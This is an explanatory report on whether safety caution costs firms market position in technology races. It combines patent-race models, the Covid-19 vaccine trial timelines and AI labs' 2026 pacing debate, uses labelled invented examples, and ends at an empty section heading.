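# Does caution cost market position in technology races?

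## The question, and how the cost of caution is counted

In a technology race, a developer's reward depends on when it finishes relative to its rivals. Drug companies race to patent a compound, aircraft makers to win airline orders with a new model, and AI companies to release the most capable system. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, at first as races for a patent. Papers such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) build on those models to study AI. Companies in a race often say they don't spend longer on safety because a developer that takes more care will lose its place to one that takes less.

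AI companies and their staff made this argument openly in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slowed by itself would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. A US Treasury official applied the argument to countries in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

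This argument has already led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to change its rules. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to make such promises depend on what competitors do. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its rule because of a forecast, which the record of earlier races can help test.

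Axios called the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Calling it that assumes an answer to this report's question, because a laboratory faces no such dilemma if either it loses little by going slower alone or its rivals cannot use the time.

The sums at stake also don't show how much a company loses by being cautious. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and reasons that they must outpace competitors to earn it back. That estimate covers the whole race, but a laboratory that tests one model for another six weeks could lose a large part of that amount or hardly any.

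### Position, profit and social benefit

Caution here means giving up time, money or performance to make a product less likely to cause harm. A drug company that runs a longer trial gives up time and money. An AI company that makes its model refuse dangerous requests may give up performance, because the model will also refuse some harmless ones.

Which developer is the leader depends on the measure. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", based on commercial evidence of two profitable quarters in a row and a strong showing against OpenAI. A different company could have held the most capable unreleased model that month. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current position, so the natural unit is months. Companies are often vaguer. Anthropic promises that, if it is ahead with a highly capable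 model, it will delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead", but it doesn't define that lead in months.

Market position is a company's share of sales, profit or users compared with its rivals, measured over a stated period. Whether a company has lost position can depend on the period chosen. A firm that launches in June instead of March may have no sales in the spring but the same share as before two years later, so it would have lost position over the spring but not over the two years.

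Market position is also different from profit. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, studied business units selling consumer and industrial goods and confirmed that buyers favour the first entrant. They also found that the first entrant's extra costs outweighed this advantage, so being first lowered long-term profit on average. A company that gives up first place may therefore lose market share and still earn more.

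A firm's market position is also distinct from the benefit to society. When a careful firm loses a sale to a rival, the buyer still gets a product, so society loses much less than the firm does. An accident harms society more than it harms the firm, because much of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an extreme case, in which firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. With enough firms in the market, it is rational for each to keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value and the race is bad for everybody. This is because a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it took part.

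### Four quantities

To judge whether caution pays for the firm that takes it, one needs four quantities.

The delay is the time that safety work adds to the finishing date. It can be far less than the time the work takes, because only delays on the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, delay the product. The monthly loss is the profit, over the life of the product, that the firm forgoes for each month the product is late. The accident saving is the drop in the probability of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the firm. The goodwill gain is whatever the firm earns because buyers, staff or regulators value safety.

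Take a firm whose extra testing delays its launch by two months, at a loss of $30 million a month. The testing cuts the chance of a billion-dollar accident from 8% to 5%, which is worth $30 million, and it wins $10 million of business from careful buyers. These numbers are invented. The net cost of caution is then

(2 × $30 million) − $30 million − $10 million = $20 million.

So caution costs this firm $20 million. Now suppose half the testing could run while engineers finished other work, so that the launch slips by one month. The delay then costs $30 million, the other two figures stay the same, and the firm comes out $10 million ahead. The firm launches late and loses sales in both cases, so the familiar argument that caution weakens market position is correct in both, but in the second case the firm would be foolish to skip the tests.

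The same figures give the break-even risk reduction, which is the fall in accident probability at which a safety measure's benefits equal the value of the market position lost. With a two-month delay, the firm must recover $60 million. Goodwill brings in $10 million, and the remaining $50 million is 5% of the $1 billion an accident would cost. The tests would therefore have to cut the risk by five percentage points, from 8% to 3%, but they cut it by only three. The break-even calculation is often more useful because people who cannot agree on the probability of an accident may still agree on whether a measure could plausibly reduce it by that much.

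If the accident would also do $4 billion of harm to outsiders who could not recover it from the firm, the three-point cut is worth $150 million to society as a whole but still only $30 million to the firm. A precaution that costs the firm money may therefore still have been worth taking.

The calculation leaves out the testers' wages and the computing they use, which are ordinary expenses to be added to the total. If caution weakens the product without delaying it, the calculation should use the sales lost to that weakness instead of the delay and the monthly loss. The monthly loss also usually varies from month to month. A two-month delay may let no one overtake if the nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is five weeks behind, the second month could be the expensive one.

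Rivals may also change their own speed in response, though the argument from competition usually assumes that they won't. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A firm that calculated its monthly loss by assuming rivals would stay at full speed would then have overestimated it. This result is theoretical and depends heavily on the commitment being convincing. The model also assumes that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, so it can't be used to estimate how much being first is worth.

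Goodwill is the hardest of the four to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers "sometimes" respond in a similar way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the evidence, because a candidate who wants to look like a good fit for Anthropic has every reason to cite its safety practices. What people say when they are offered a job is weak evidence of what they would have done otherwise. Better evidence would be a candidate who took lower pay to join, or a buyer who paid more for the safer product.

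Caution can earn a firm fewer delays from regulators as well as goodwill. Nolan reports that in 2026 US officials forced OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of the model's capabilities. A developer that could satisfy officials sooner might have avoided those weeks of delay, and so recovered part of the time it spent on safety work.

### Why cases mislead

Estimating these quantities from how careful firms did in past races is hard, because the cases people remember are a poor sample of the ones that happened.

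Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford's business school, spent his career studying how failed firms go missing from the evidence, a problem Krakovsky (2004) describes. Firms that follow risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly. Those that do badly close or change course, and records of what they tried become scarce. Suppose a hundred firms take care and each earns 10, while another hundred rush, and half of those earn 20 while the other half earn nothing and go bankrupt. Both groups average 10, but anyone who studies only the firms still trading will find that those that rushed earned twice as much as the careful ones.

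*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) showed that an error of this kind had distorted research on the value of being first. Earlier studies had left out companies that did not survive. Golder and Tellis used historical records to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including those that had failed. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was much lower than other studies had reported.

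Gaps in the historical record distort judgments about caution in more than one direction. A firm that tested for an extra year, ran out of money and closed leaves no accident to investigate, and few people write its history, so caution looks less harmful to firms than it was. Accidents lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, so people remember the firms that rushed and failed, and haste looks more harmful than it was. Firms that rushed and succeeded tend to appear in the record as good competitors, with no mention of the risk. Denrell similarly noticed that people call a gamble that succeeded "visionary management" and one that failed "reckless behavior". Because these errors run in different directions, nobody can correct for them with a small adjustment for or against caution.

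Companies may also attribute a delay to safety when it has another cause. A company whose product is not ready has a good reason to say it is holding the product back for safety, because that sounds responsible and admitting the real cause sounds like failure. A company that is tired or short of money might welcome a slowdown for the same reason. Commentators raised this suspicion as soon as Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. The full headline of EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) included the question of whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". However, a motive to mislabel a delay does not show that any company did so.

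Misreporting by drug companies has been measured, though there the companies were hiding safety problems. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. In 2015 FDA researchers compared these letters with the companies' own press releases. The press releases matched 93 of the 687 points in the letters, or 14%, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They matched 22 of the 150 points about safety and 30 of the 191 about efficacy, so the companies had left out about 85% of the concerns on those two subjects. The FDA cited that figure in 2025, when it began publishing such letters in bulk. Publishing the letters seems to change what companies disclose. In July 2026 Ascelia Pharma gave few details about the rejection of its imaging drug, then issued a fuller account days after the FDA put the letter online,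 PharmaVoice reported.

### Two checks

A case is worth using only if safety work caused the delay and the delay caused the change in market position.

A company's announcement is the weakest evidence of what caused a delay. A regulator's letter, a dated test report or a schedule showing what else was unfinished at the time is better. Checking the cause rules out some tempting examples, including cases in which the testing was real but something slower was holding up the launch. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, but according to Nolan it did so to comply with export controls, so the episode isn't evidence of how the company's own safety work affects its market position.

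Measuring how a delay changed market position requires a comparison with what would have happened without the delay, which nobody observes. If sales were already falling before the delay, or a rival won customers by charging less, that suggests another cause. The delay is the more likely explanation if a rival released its product during the gap, the customers who left went to that rival, and they stayed there after the late product arrived.

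Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to serve its mission shows how much evidence the checks require. Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times circumstances have left it no choice, in which case caution may not have been the cause. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race in September 2026. This is consistent with caution not having hurt the company, but also with caution having slowed its growth. Telling which is true would require the date of each choice and each rival's sales in the months that followed. The same difficulty applies to the pauses at AI companies in 2026.

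The judgment then follows a fixed order. The first step is to find out how many days the safety work added to the critical path and put a price on them. This step comes first because it can settle a case by itself, since safety work that finishes while the company is still waiting for something else causes no delay. The second step is to ask whether any rival was close enough to use the time. The third is to weigh the loss against the accidents avoided and the goodwill earned. If caution still costs the firm something, the last step is to ask whether a rule that binds every competitor would remove the cost. Amodei (2026) thinks it would in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that coordinated pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

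## How much delay safety work adds

Safety work delays a launch only if it lengthens the critical path. A task off that path has slack, meaning it can overrun by some amount without delaying the launch.

In a hypothetical example, engineers finish designing a medical device in week 20, and fitting out the factory then takes eight weeks. Without safety tests, the device launches in week 28. The tests take ten weeks, and the delay they cause depends on when they start.

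| When the tests start | When the tests end | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 28, once the factory is ready | Week 38 | Week 38 | Ten weeks |
| Week 20, once the design is ready | Week 30 | Week 30 | Two weeks |
| Week 18, on a late prototype | Week 28 | Week 28 | None |

A company that starts testing in week 20 would also gain little by cutting the tests from ten weeks to one. It would launch only two weeks sooner, because the factory would not be ready before week 28. Starting in week 18 removes the delay, but the engineers are still changing the device then, so the results may not hold for the finished version and the company may have to repeat some tests.

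The delay depends on the kind of safety work. Testing done alongside other work adds time only if it takes longer than that work. A test that the product must pass before release adds whatever testing time remains once everything else is ready. Redesign tends to take longer, because engineers must change the product and then retest it. In a staged release, the company sells to a few customers first and widens access as evidence comes in. It gives up some early sales but can keep its launch date. A full stop suspends all work on the product, so it delays release by as long as the stop lasts.

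Safety work also costs money, but spending more does not by itself help a rival catch up. A company with enough money can even spend it to save time, by starting later tasks before it knows whether the earlier ones have succeeded. If an earlier task fails, the company loses what it spent on the later ones.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccine programmes of 2020 saved time in this way on a very large scale. Vaccine development generally takes ten years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). The first Americans outside a trial received a Covid-19 vaccine on December 14, 2020, about eleven months after research began. Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme, supported six vaccine candidates.

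Vaccine trials normally run in sequence. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 tests up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests thousands. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that every company in phase 3 by January 2021 had started that phase before completing phase 1. One company said it might normally take six months to review its phase 2 data, but this time it took three weeks. At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. All six still collected early safety data from a small number of people before they gave the vaccine to thousands.

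Companies also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Gary Disbrow, acting director of the federal agency that funded much of the work, said in Bloomberg Opinion's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient* that waiting for phase 3 results would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months. By January 2021, five of the six companies were manufacturing at commercial scale, though only Pfizer and Moderna had permission to supply their vaccines in the United States.

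The government and the companies split the financial risk differently for each vaccine. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received $954 million in federal money for development as well as orders for doses. Pfizer, working with the German firm BioNTech, took no federal development money. Its first US contract promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but the government would pay only after the FDA authorised the vaccine and the doses arrived (Lauerman, 2020, *U.S. government secures 100 million doses of Pfizer, BioNTech vaccine*). Pfizer expected to put more than $1 billion of its own money at risk that year. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, told Time that if the FDA rejected the vaccine, the company would lose only money.

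The US health department's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* says that doing the development steps simultaneously "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". That is fair for early manufacturing, since a company can throw away doses of a vaccine that fails, but less accurate for the programme as a whole. An application for a full vaccine licence typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, whereas the emergency authorisations of December 2020 rested on a median of about two months. The FDA said most adverse events appear within six weeks, so the shorter period would catch most of them, but regulators still had less evidence than usual at launch. In effect, the authorisation was a staged release, with the trials continuing while the public received the vaccine.

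Part of the usual timetable also protects company budgets and has little to do with patients. *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, a paper on Pfizer's Covid-19 pill, explains that taking a drug from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant normally takes two to three years, partly because managers stop at several points to decide whether the drug still deserves the money. For the pill, they went ahead assuming it would succeed. Counting the whole normal timetable as delay caused by safety work would include those stops.

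### Moderna's slower trial

Moderna and Pfizer both began phase 3 on July 27, 2020. On August 25 Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's scientific head, told Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, to slow the trial because it had too few Black and Hispanic volunteers to show that the vaccine worked well for them. According to an account in the Deccan Herald that November, Moderna faced a delay of up to three weeks, which would give Pfizer an obvious lead. Bancel called slowing the trial "the hardest decision I made this year".

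By August 28, Moderna had enrolled 17,458 of the 30,000 volunteers it needed, according to Sharecast's *Moderna slows Covid-19 vaccine trial enrollment*. SouthGATV's *Moderna increases minority numbers in its vaccine trial* calculated that the trial could have filled by mid-September at that week's pace. Moderna announced that enrolment was complete on October 22 (American Hospital Association, 2020), about five weeks later than projected, but caution may not account for all of that delay.

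Before applying to the FDA, Moderna had agreed to collect two months of safety data on at least half of its volunteers after their second dose. The 15,000th volunteer received that dose on September 25, so Bancel expected to apply on November 25 at the earliest, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna CEO says coronavirus vaccine won't be ready for FDA*. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart, so these volunteers had joined by about August 28, before the slowdown could have had much effect. Recruiting the other half faster would not have let Moderna apply sooner.

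Slower enrolment could also have delayed the results, because a vaccine trial needs a certain number of infections to show whether the vaccine works (Langreth 2020), and more volunteers would have reached that number sooner. But infections were at record levels that autumn, and Bancel learned on November 15 that the vaccine worked, ten days before Moderna could apply. Moderna applied on November 30, when it had a fuller set of results. The slowdown can therefore hardly have added more than the five days between November 25 and November 30.

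Pfizer had applied on November 20, according to Fortune (2020), and would have been first even if Moderna had saved all five days. Pfizer's doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's were 28, which alone brought Pfizer's safety data forward by a week. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later (Axios, *FDA authorizes Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*, 2020). Moderna doesn't seem to have lost US orders by coming second, since by March 2021 the government had contracts for 300 million doses from each company. Moderna's slower recruitment also helped raise the share of minority volunteers from roughly a quarter to 37%.

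The requirement for two months of safety data probably delayed Moderna more than the slower recruitment did, but it applied to Pfizer too. Bourla learned on November 8 that Pfizer's vaccine worked, and the company applied for emergency authorisation twelve days later, after reaching the safety threshold described in Chemistry World's *Pfizer–BioNTech reach safety threshold for emergency authorisation*. The rule delayed both companies by similar amounts, so it did little to change the gap between them.

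AstraZeneca began its US phase 3 trial of a Covid-19 vaccine on August 31, 2020, three weeks before Johnson & Johnson, but had to halt it while the FDA investigated a safety concern. By March 2021 Johnson & Johnson had US authorisation and AstraZeneca did not. The halt may not fully explain the difference, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose, so its trial could produce results sooner.

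### Testing AI models before release

Figures on AI testing usually give the time testers had or the cost of testing, neither of which is the same as delay. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). The Decoder's summary of the same report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

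The change is good evidence that OpenAI's testers had less time and that people involved thought competition was the reason. It does not show that OpenAI now releases each model six months sooner, because GPT-4 may not have been ready in every other respect six months before its release.

OpenAI has also tested models while it was still building them. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before launch, with access over several months to versions from different stages of training. Such testing may add no delay, but it has the same drawback as testing a prototype of the medical device. An early version may lack abilities that the model gains later and safeguards that engineers have yet to add, so somebody still has to test the final version. Those last tests are the most likely to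 delay the launch, and a few days may be too short for them even after months of earlier work. A laboratory could show how much delay its testing causes by publishing, for each model, the date when everything else was ready and the date when the tests ended.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of complying with the main American proposals for AI safety laws, which would require the largest developers to publish safety policies and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would cost at most 0.1% of that. People who worked at AI laboratories told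 him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits.

Alexander then converted the cost into computing power. If the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, the higher costs would shorten it by three to six days.

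That is a strong argument about the two countries if the 1% is roughly right. It is much weaker for two American companies, which may be only weeks apart. The 1% also combines money and time, and one can increase without the other. On a training budget of $50 billion, 1% is $500 million, but a company could spend all of it on tests that run during training without changing the release date. A final test that costs very little could still delay a finished model by three weeks.

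### The delay from skipping tests

Counting every hour of safety work as delay overstates how much caution slows a company down. So does leaving out the rework the company may face later if it skips safety tests.

Take the company that starts testing its medical device in week 20 and so launches two weeks late. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the device has a serious fault. If the tests find it, repairs take another four weeks. If the company skips the tests, customers find the fault, and the company has to withdraw the device for twenty weeks. The expected time lost is then

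with tests: 2 + (0.25 × 4) = 3 weeks

without tests: 0.25 × 20 = 5 weeks.

Skipping the tests gets the device to market sooner but loses more selling time on average. With these figures, testing saves time whenever the chance of a fault is above one in eight. The calculation assumes that the tests catch every fault and that a week off the market does as much harm as a week's delay before launch. If the tests missed half the faults, the chance of a fault would have to be higher for testing to save time.

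One of the vaccine companies similarly put off finding the smallest dose that would protect people, telling GAO that the emergency left no time for it. The company chose a dose with the best chance of working, accepting that it might be more than people needed, and said it could look for a smaller one later. The choice was reasonable in a pandemic, but it may also have slowed vaccination. Factories were short of capacity, and if doses were larger than necessary, the same output protected fewer people.

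Governments can also cause delay after an accident. Alexander expects them to overreact to a catastrophe, and thinks even a small AI accident could set off a panic that affects the industry as the September 11 attacks affected aviation. If so, a developer that skips a test risks losing time to new restrictions as well as repairs, and the restrictions could delay its more careful rivals too.

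## What a delay costs when the winner takes everything

Whether a delay loses a race depends on what rivals do in the meantime, which nobody knows in advance. Economists therefore model discovery as random, so a delay gives rivals some chance of finishing first. In the simplest models, the winner gets the whole reward. Most real markets leave something for the runner-up, so these models often overstate the cost of a delay, but they make it easy to see what that cost depends on.

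### Random discovery and a single prize

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms competing for one prize. Each firm pays a sum at the start that determines its discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds if it has not already done so. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year has about a 4% chance of succeeding each month until it succeeds, and waits two years on average. A firm with rate h has succeeded by time t with probability 1 − exp(−ht), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Spending more raises the rate, though beyond some point each extra dollar adds less.

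Loury found that each firm spends less when more rivals enter, because its chance of winning falls while its costs stay the same. The first discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are looking for it. Each firm also spends more than is best for society, because it ignores how its own speed reduces its rivals' chances.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how firms pay and got the opposite result for spending. Their firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone wins, and each firm spends more when rivals enter. A firm gains from speeding up because winning now is worth more than still being in the race. Extra rivals lower the value of still being in the race, so each firm gains more from speeding up.

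An invented example shows both effects. The prize is worth $100 million, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a firm that spends x million dollars has a discovery rate of 0.1 × √x a year.

| Number of firms | Spending per firm, paid once | Average wait for a discovery | Spending per firm per year, until someone wins | Average wait for a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.3 million | 17 months | $12.9 million | 17 months |
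| 3 | $10.5 million | 12 months | $16.7 million | 10 months |
| 4 | $8.9 million | 10 months | $18.7 million | 7 months |

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, traced the disagreement to this difference in costs and thought running costs more realistic, because firms can stop work once a rival has the patent. In Reinganum's own model, firms can change their spending during the race, and they too spend more when they face more rivals, provided the patent keeps out all imitators. Many real projects have both kinds of cost. A company cannot get back all the money it put into a factory, but it can stop paying for experiments. The two models agree that somebody is likely to finish sooner when there are more competitors, which is the important point for a firm considering a delay.

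Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, and that research may be "excessively fast". *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that a firm's interest differs from society's because the firm values winning the whole prize, while society gains only from getting the product sooner than the next firm would have delivered it. A company that finishes a month before its rival might collect $100 million for bringing the product to the public a month earlier.

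### Firms that already sell an older product

A company that already dominates a market has different reasons to hurry from a company trying to enter it. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 million a year from its current product and would earn $12 million from an improved version. If a challenger gets the improved version instead, competition would leave the incumbent with $4 million a year and the challenger with $5 million.

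Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the incumbent would win such a race. They assumed that invention is predictable, so the firm willing to spend more is sure to get the patent. In the example, winning rather than losing is worth $8 million a year to the incumbent but only $5 million to the challenger, so the incumbent outbids it. The incumbent gains more because one firm with the market to itself earns more than two competitors earn together.

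Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, defended the opposite conclusion, which Reinganum had first reached in 1983. When discovery is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning $10 million a year until somebody succeeds, so its own success would add only $2 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of the incumbent's new profit would replace profit it already had, while the challenger has none to replace.

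The two results apply in different conditions. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) explains that in Reinganum's 1983 model, the incumbent's wish to keep a challenger out can still outweigh the replacement effect, but only if the old product can go on competing with the new one. In the example, the old product can still compete, so either firm might invest more. If the new product made the old one worthless, the winner would earn $12 million and the loser nothing. Both firms would then have the same amount at stake, but the incumbent would have less reason to end the race quickly because it would earn $10 million a year until the race ended.

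Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on firms being unable to sell their patents. Salant showed that if firms can sell them, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins (*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, 1982). The replacement effect can also change over time. In Parra's model, a leader invests more as its patent nears expiry because it has less profit from that patent left to lose.

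For an incumbent, the cost of caution therefore comes almost entirely from the chance that a rival launches first. In the example, if no challenger arrives, launching the improved product a year late costs the incumbent $2 million, because it goes on selling the old one. But if a challenger launches first, the incumbent's profit falls from $10 million a year to $4 million for as long as the two compete.

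### The price of a delay

Take a firm with discovery rate a and no older product to sell. Its rivals' discovery rates add up to b, the discount rate is r and the prize is V. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is exp(−(a + b)t), and a prize won at that time is worth V × exp(−rt) today. Multiplying these by the firm's discovery rate and adding up over all future times gives the value of the race to the firm:

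∫ a × V × exp(−(a + b + r)t) dt = aV / (a + b + r)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Lee and Wilde use the same expression for the expected prize, before subtracting costs. If discounting is negligible, it becomes V × a/(a + b), so the firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total discovery rate.

Now the firm stops for a time d to do safety work, while its rivals carry on at the same speed. The chance that none of them succeeds in that time is exp(−bd), and the wait itself reduces the prize's present value by a factor of exp(−rd). If the race is still open afterwards, the firm is in the same position as when it stopped. The delay therefore multiplies the value of the race by

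exp(−(b + r)d).

The firm's own discovery rate does not affect this factor. A fast firm and a slow firm lose the same percentage, although the fast firm loses more money because its place in the race was worth more. The factor is also the same for a company deciding how long to hold back a finished product. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies a similar decision by researchers who have made a breakthrough and can let the idea mature before they publish, but may find that somebody else publishes first.

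If an accident would destroy the prize, the firm also has to multiply by its chance of avoiding one. Caution pays when

exp(−(b + r)d) × (1 − accident chance with care) > 1 − accident chance with haste.

Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and three months of safety work cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 5%. A firm that skips this work keeps 80% of the value of the race whatever its rivals do, while the share a careful firm keeps depends on its rivals' discovery rate.

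| Rivals' discovery rate per year | Rivals' average time to succeed | Value lost to the delay | Value kept with care | Value kept with haste | Does caution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 5% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 14% | 82% | 80% | Yes, just |
| 2 | 6 months | 41% | 56% | 80% | No |

The firm breaks even when b is about 0.59, meaning its rivals would need about 20 months on average. Against faster rivals, it does better to skip the safety work.

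A shorter delay can make caution worthwhile. With the same fall in accident risk, the longest delay that leaves the firm no worse off is about ten months when b is 0.1, a little over three months when b is 0.5, and almost a month when b is 2. A firm that launched only three weeks late, because it did most of the testing while engineers finished other work, would gain from caution even against the very fast rivals in the last case.

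The break-even risk reduction also grows quickly as rivals get faster. For a three-month delay to be worthwhile, the safety work must cut the accident chance from 20% to about 16% when b is 0.1, and to about 7% when b is 0.5. When b is 2, no reduction is large enough, because even a perfectly safe product would leave the firm with 59% of the value of the race, compared with 80% without the delay.

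New competitors make a delay more expensive because they add to b. In the $100 million race with two firms, a three-month delay costs the delayed firm about 11% of the value of its expected prize. With four firms, the same delay costs about 22% if they paid all their research costs at the start, or 30% if they pay as they go. The loss is larger when firms pay as they go because competition then makes each rival spend more on speed.

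### When the runner-up earns something

Under the formula, a firm that comes second earns nothing. Reinganum's 1982 model includes a smaller reward for imitators, and a larger reward makes every firm do its research more slowly. Firms still do some research even when imitators earn as much as the inventor, because there may be no invention to imitate. Adding rivals can also reduce each firm's spending if they all share the market. In one of Reinganum's examples, each firm would earn 44% of the patent's value if there were two firms and 16% if there were four.

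A second prize greatly reduces the cost of delay. Suppose b and the cautious firm's own rate are both 2. If the loser earns half as much as the winner, a three-month delay costs 14% of the value of the race instead of 41%. If an accident would destroy whichever prize the firm won, caution is now slightly better, leaving the firm with 81% of the value, compared with 80% without it.

The gap between first and second place can be smaller still. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared teams of biologists who raced to work out the structure of the same protein. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If a company that came second also earned 21% less, the three-month delay would cost it about 6%. Citations are a poor guide to company earnings, though, because a scientist can cite both papers, while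 a customer may buy only one of two competing products.

Scientists seem to cut corners even though the loser still gets so much. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same public archive of protein structures and found that structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Low quality here means less accurate, not dangerous, but the scientists faced the same choice between taking more time and finishing first.

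*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition between AI laboratories as a contest in which arriving first helps but does not guarantee winning. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, and the three laboratories share the other half regardless of the order in which they arrive. A month's head start raises a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 8%. Leaving accidents aside, each month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75%, with 2.5 points coming from the worse odds and the rest from discounting. In the winner-takes-all formula, the same monthly loss would correspond to a b of about 0.3, low enough for caution to be worthwhile in the three-month example. However, the benefit of a head start is an assumption rather than a measurement. Its value was chosen so that racing laboratories would put half their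 computing power into research.

### When past progress counts

The formula also treats a firm that has worked for five years as no closer to success than one that started yesterday, as long as their discovery rates are the same. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, because "no firm can ever pull ahead". The formula therefore cannot represent a lead measured in months. But firms usually get closer to finishing as they work, often by completing several stages in turn.

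Because the formula leaves out the firm's lead, it can overstate or understate the cost of a delay. Suppose a firm will finish in month 18 and its only rival in month 24. Someone who knew only that the rival needs two years on average would set b at 0.5 and put the cost of a three-month delay at 14%. But the firm would still finish three months ahead, so the delay would cost it about 2.5%, all from discounting. If the rival were due in month 19 instead, the same delay would cost the firm the whole prize. A firm that can observe its rivals' progress should therefore use the chance that one of them finishes during the delay, not an average over the whole race.

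### When an accident costs more or less than the prize

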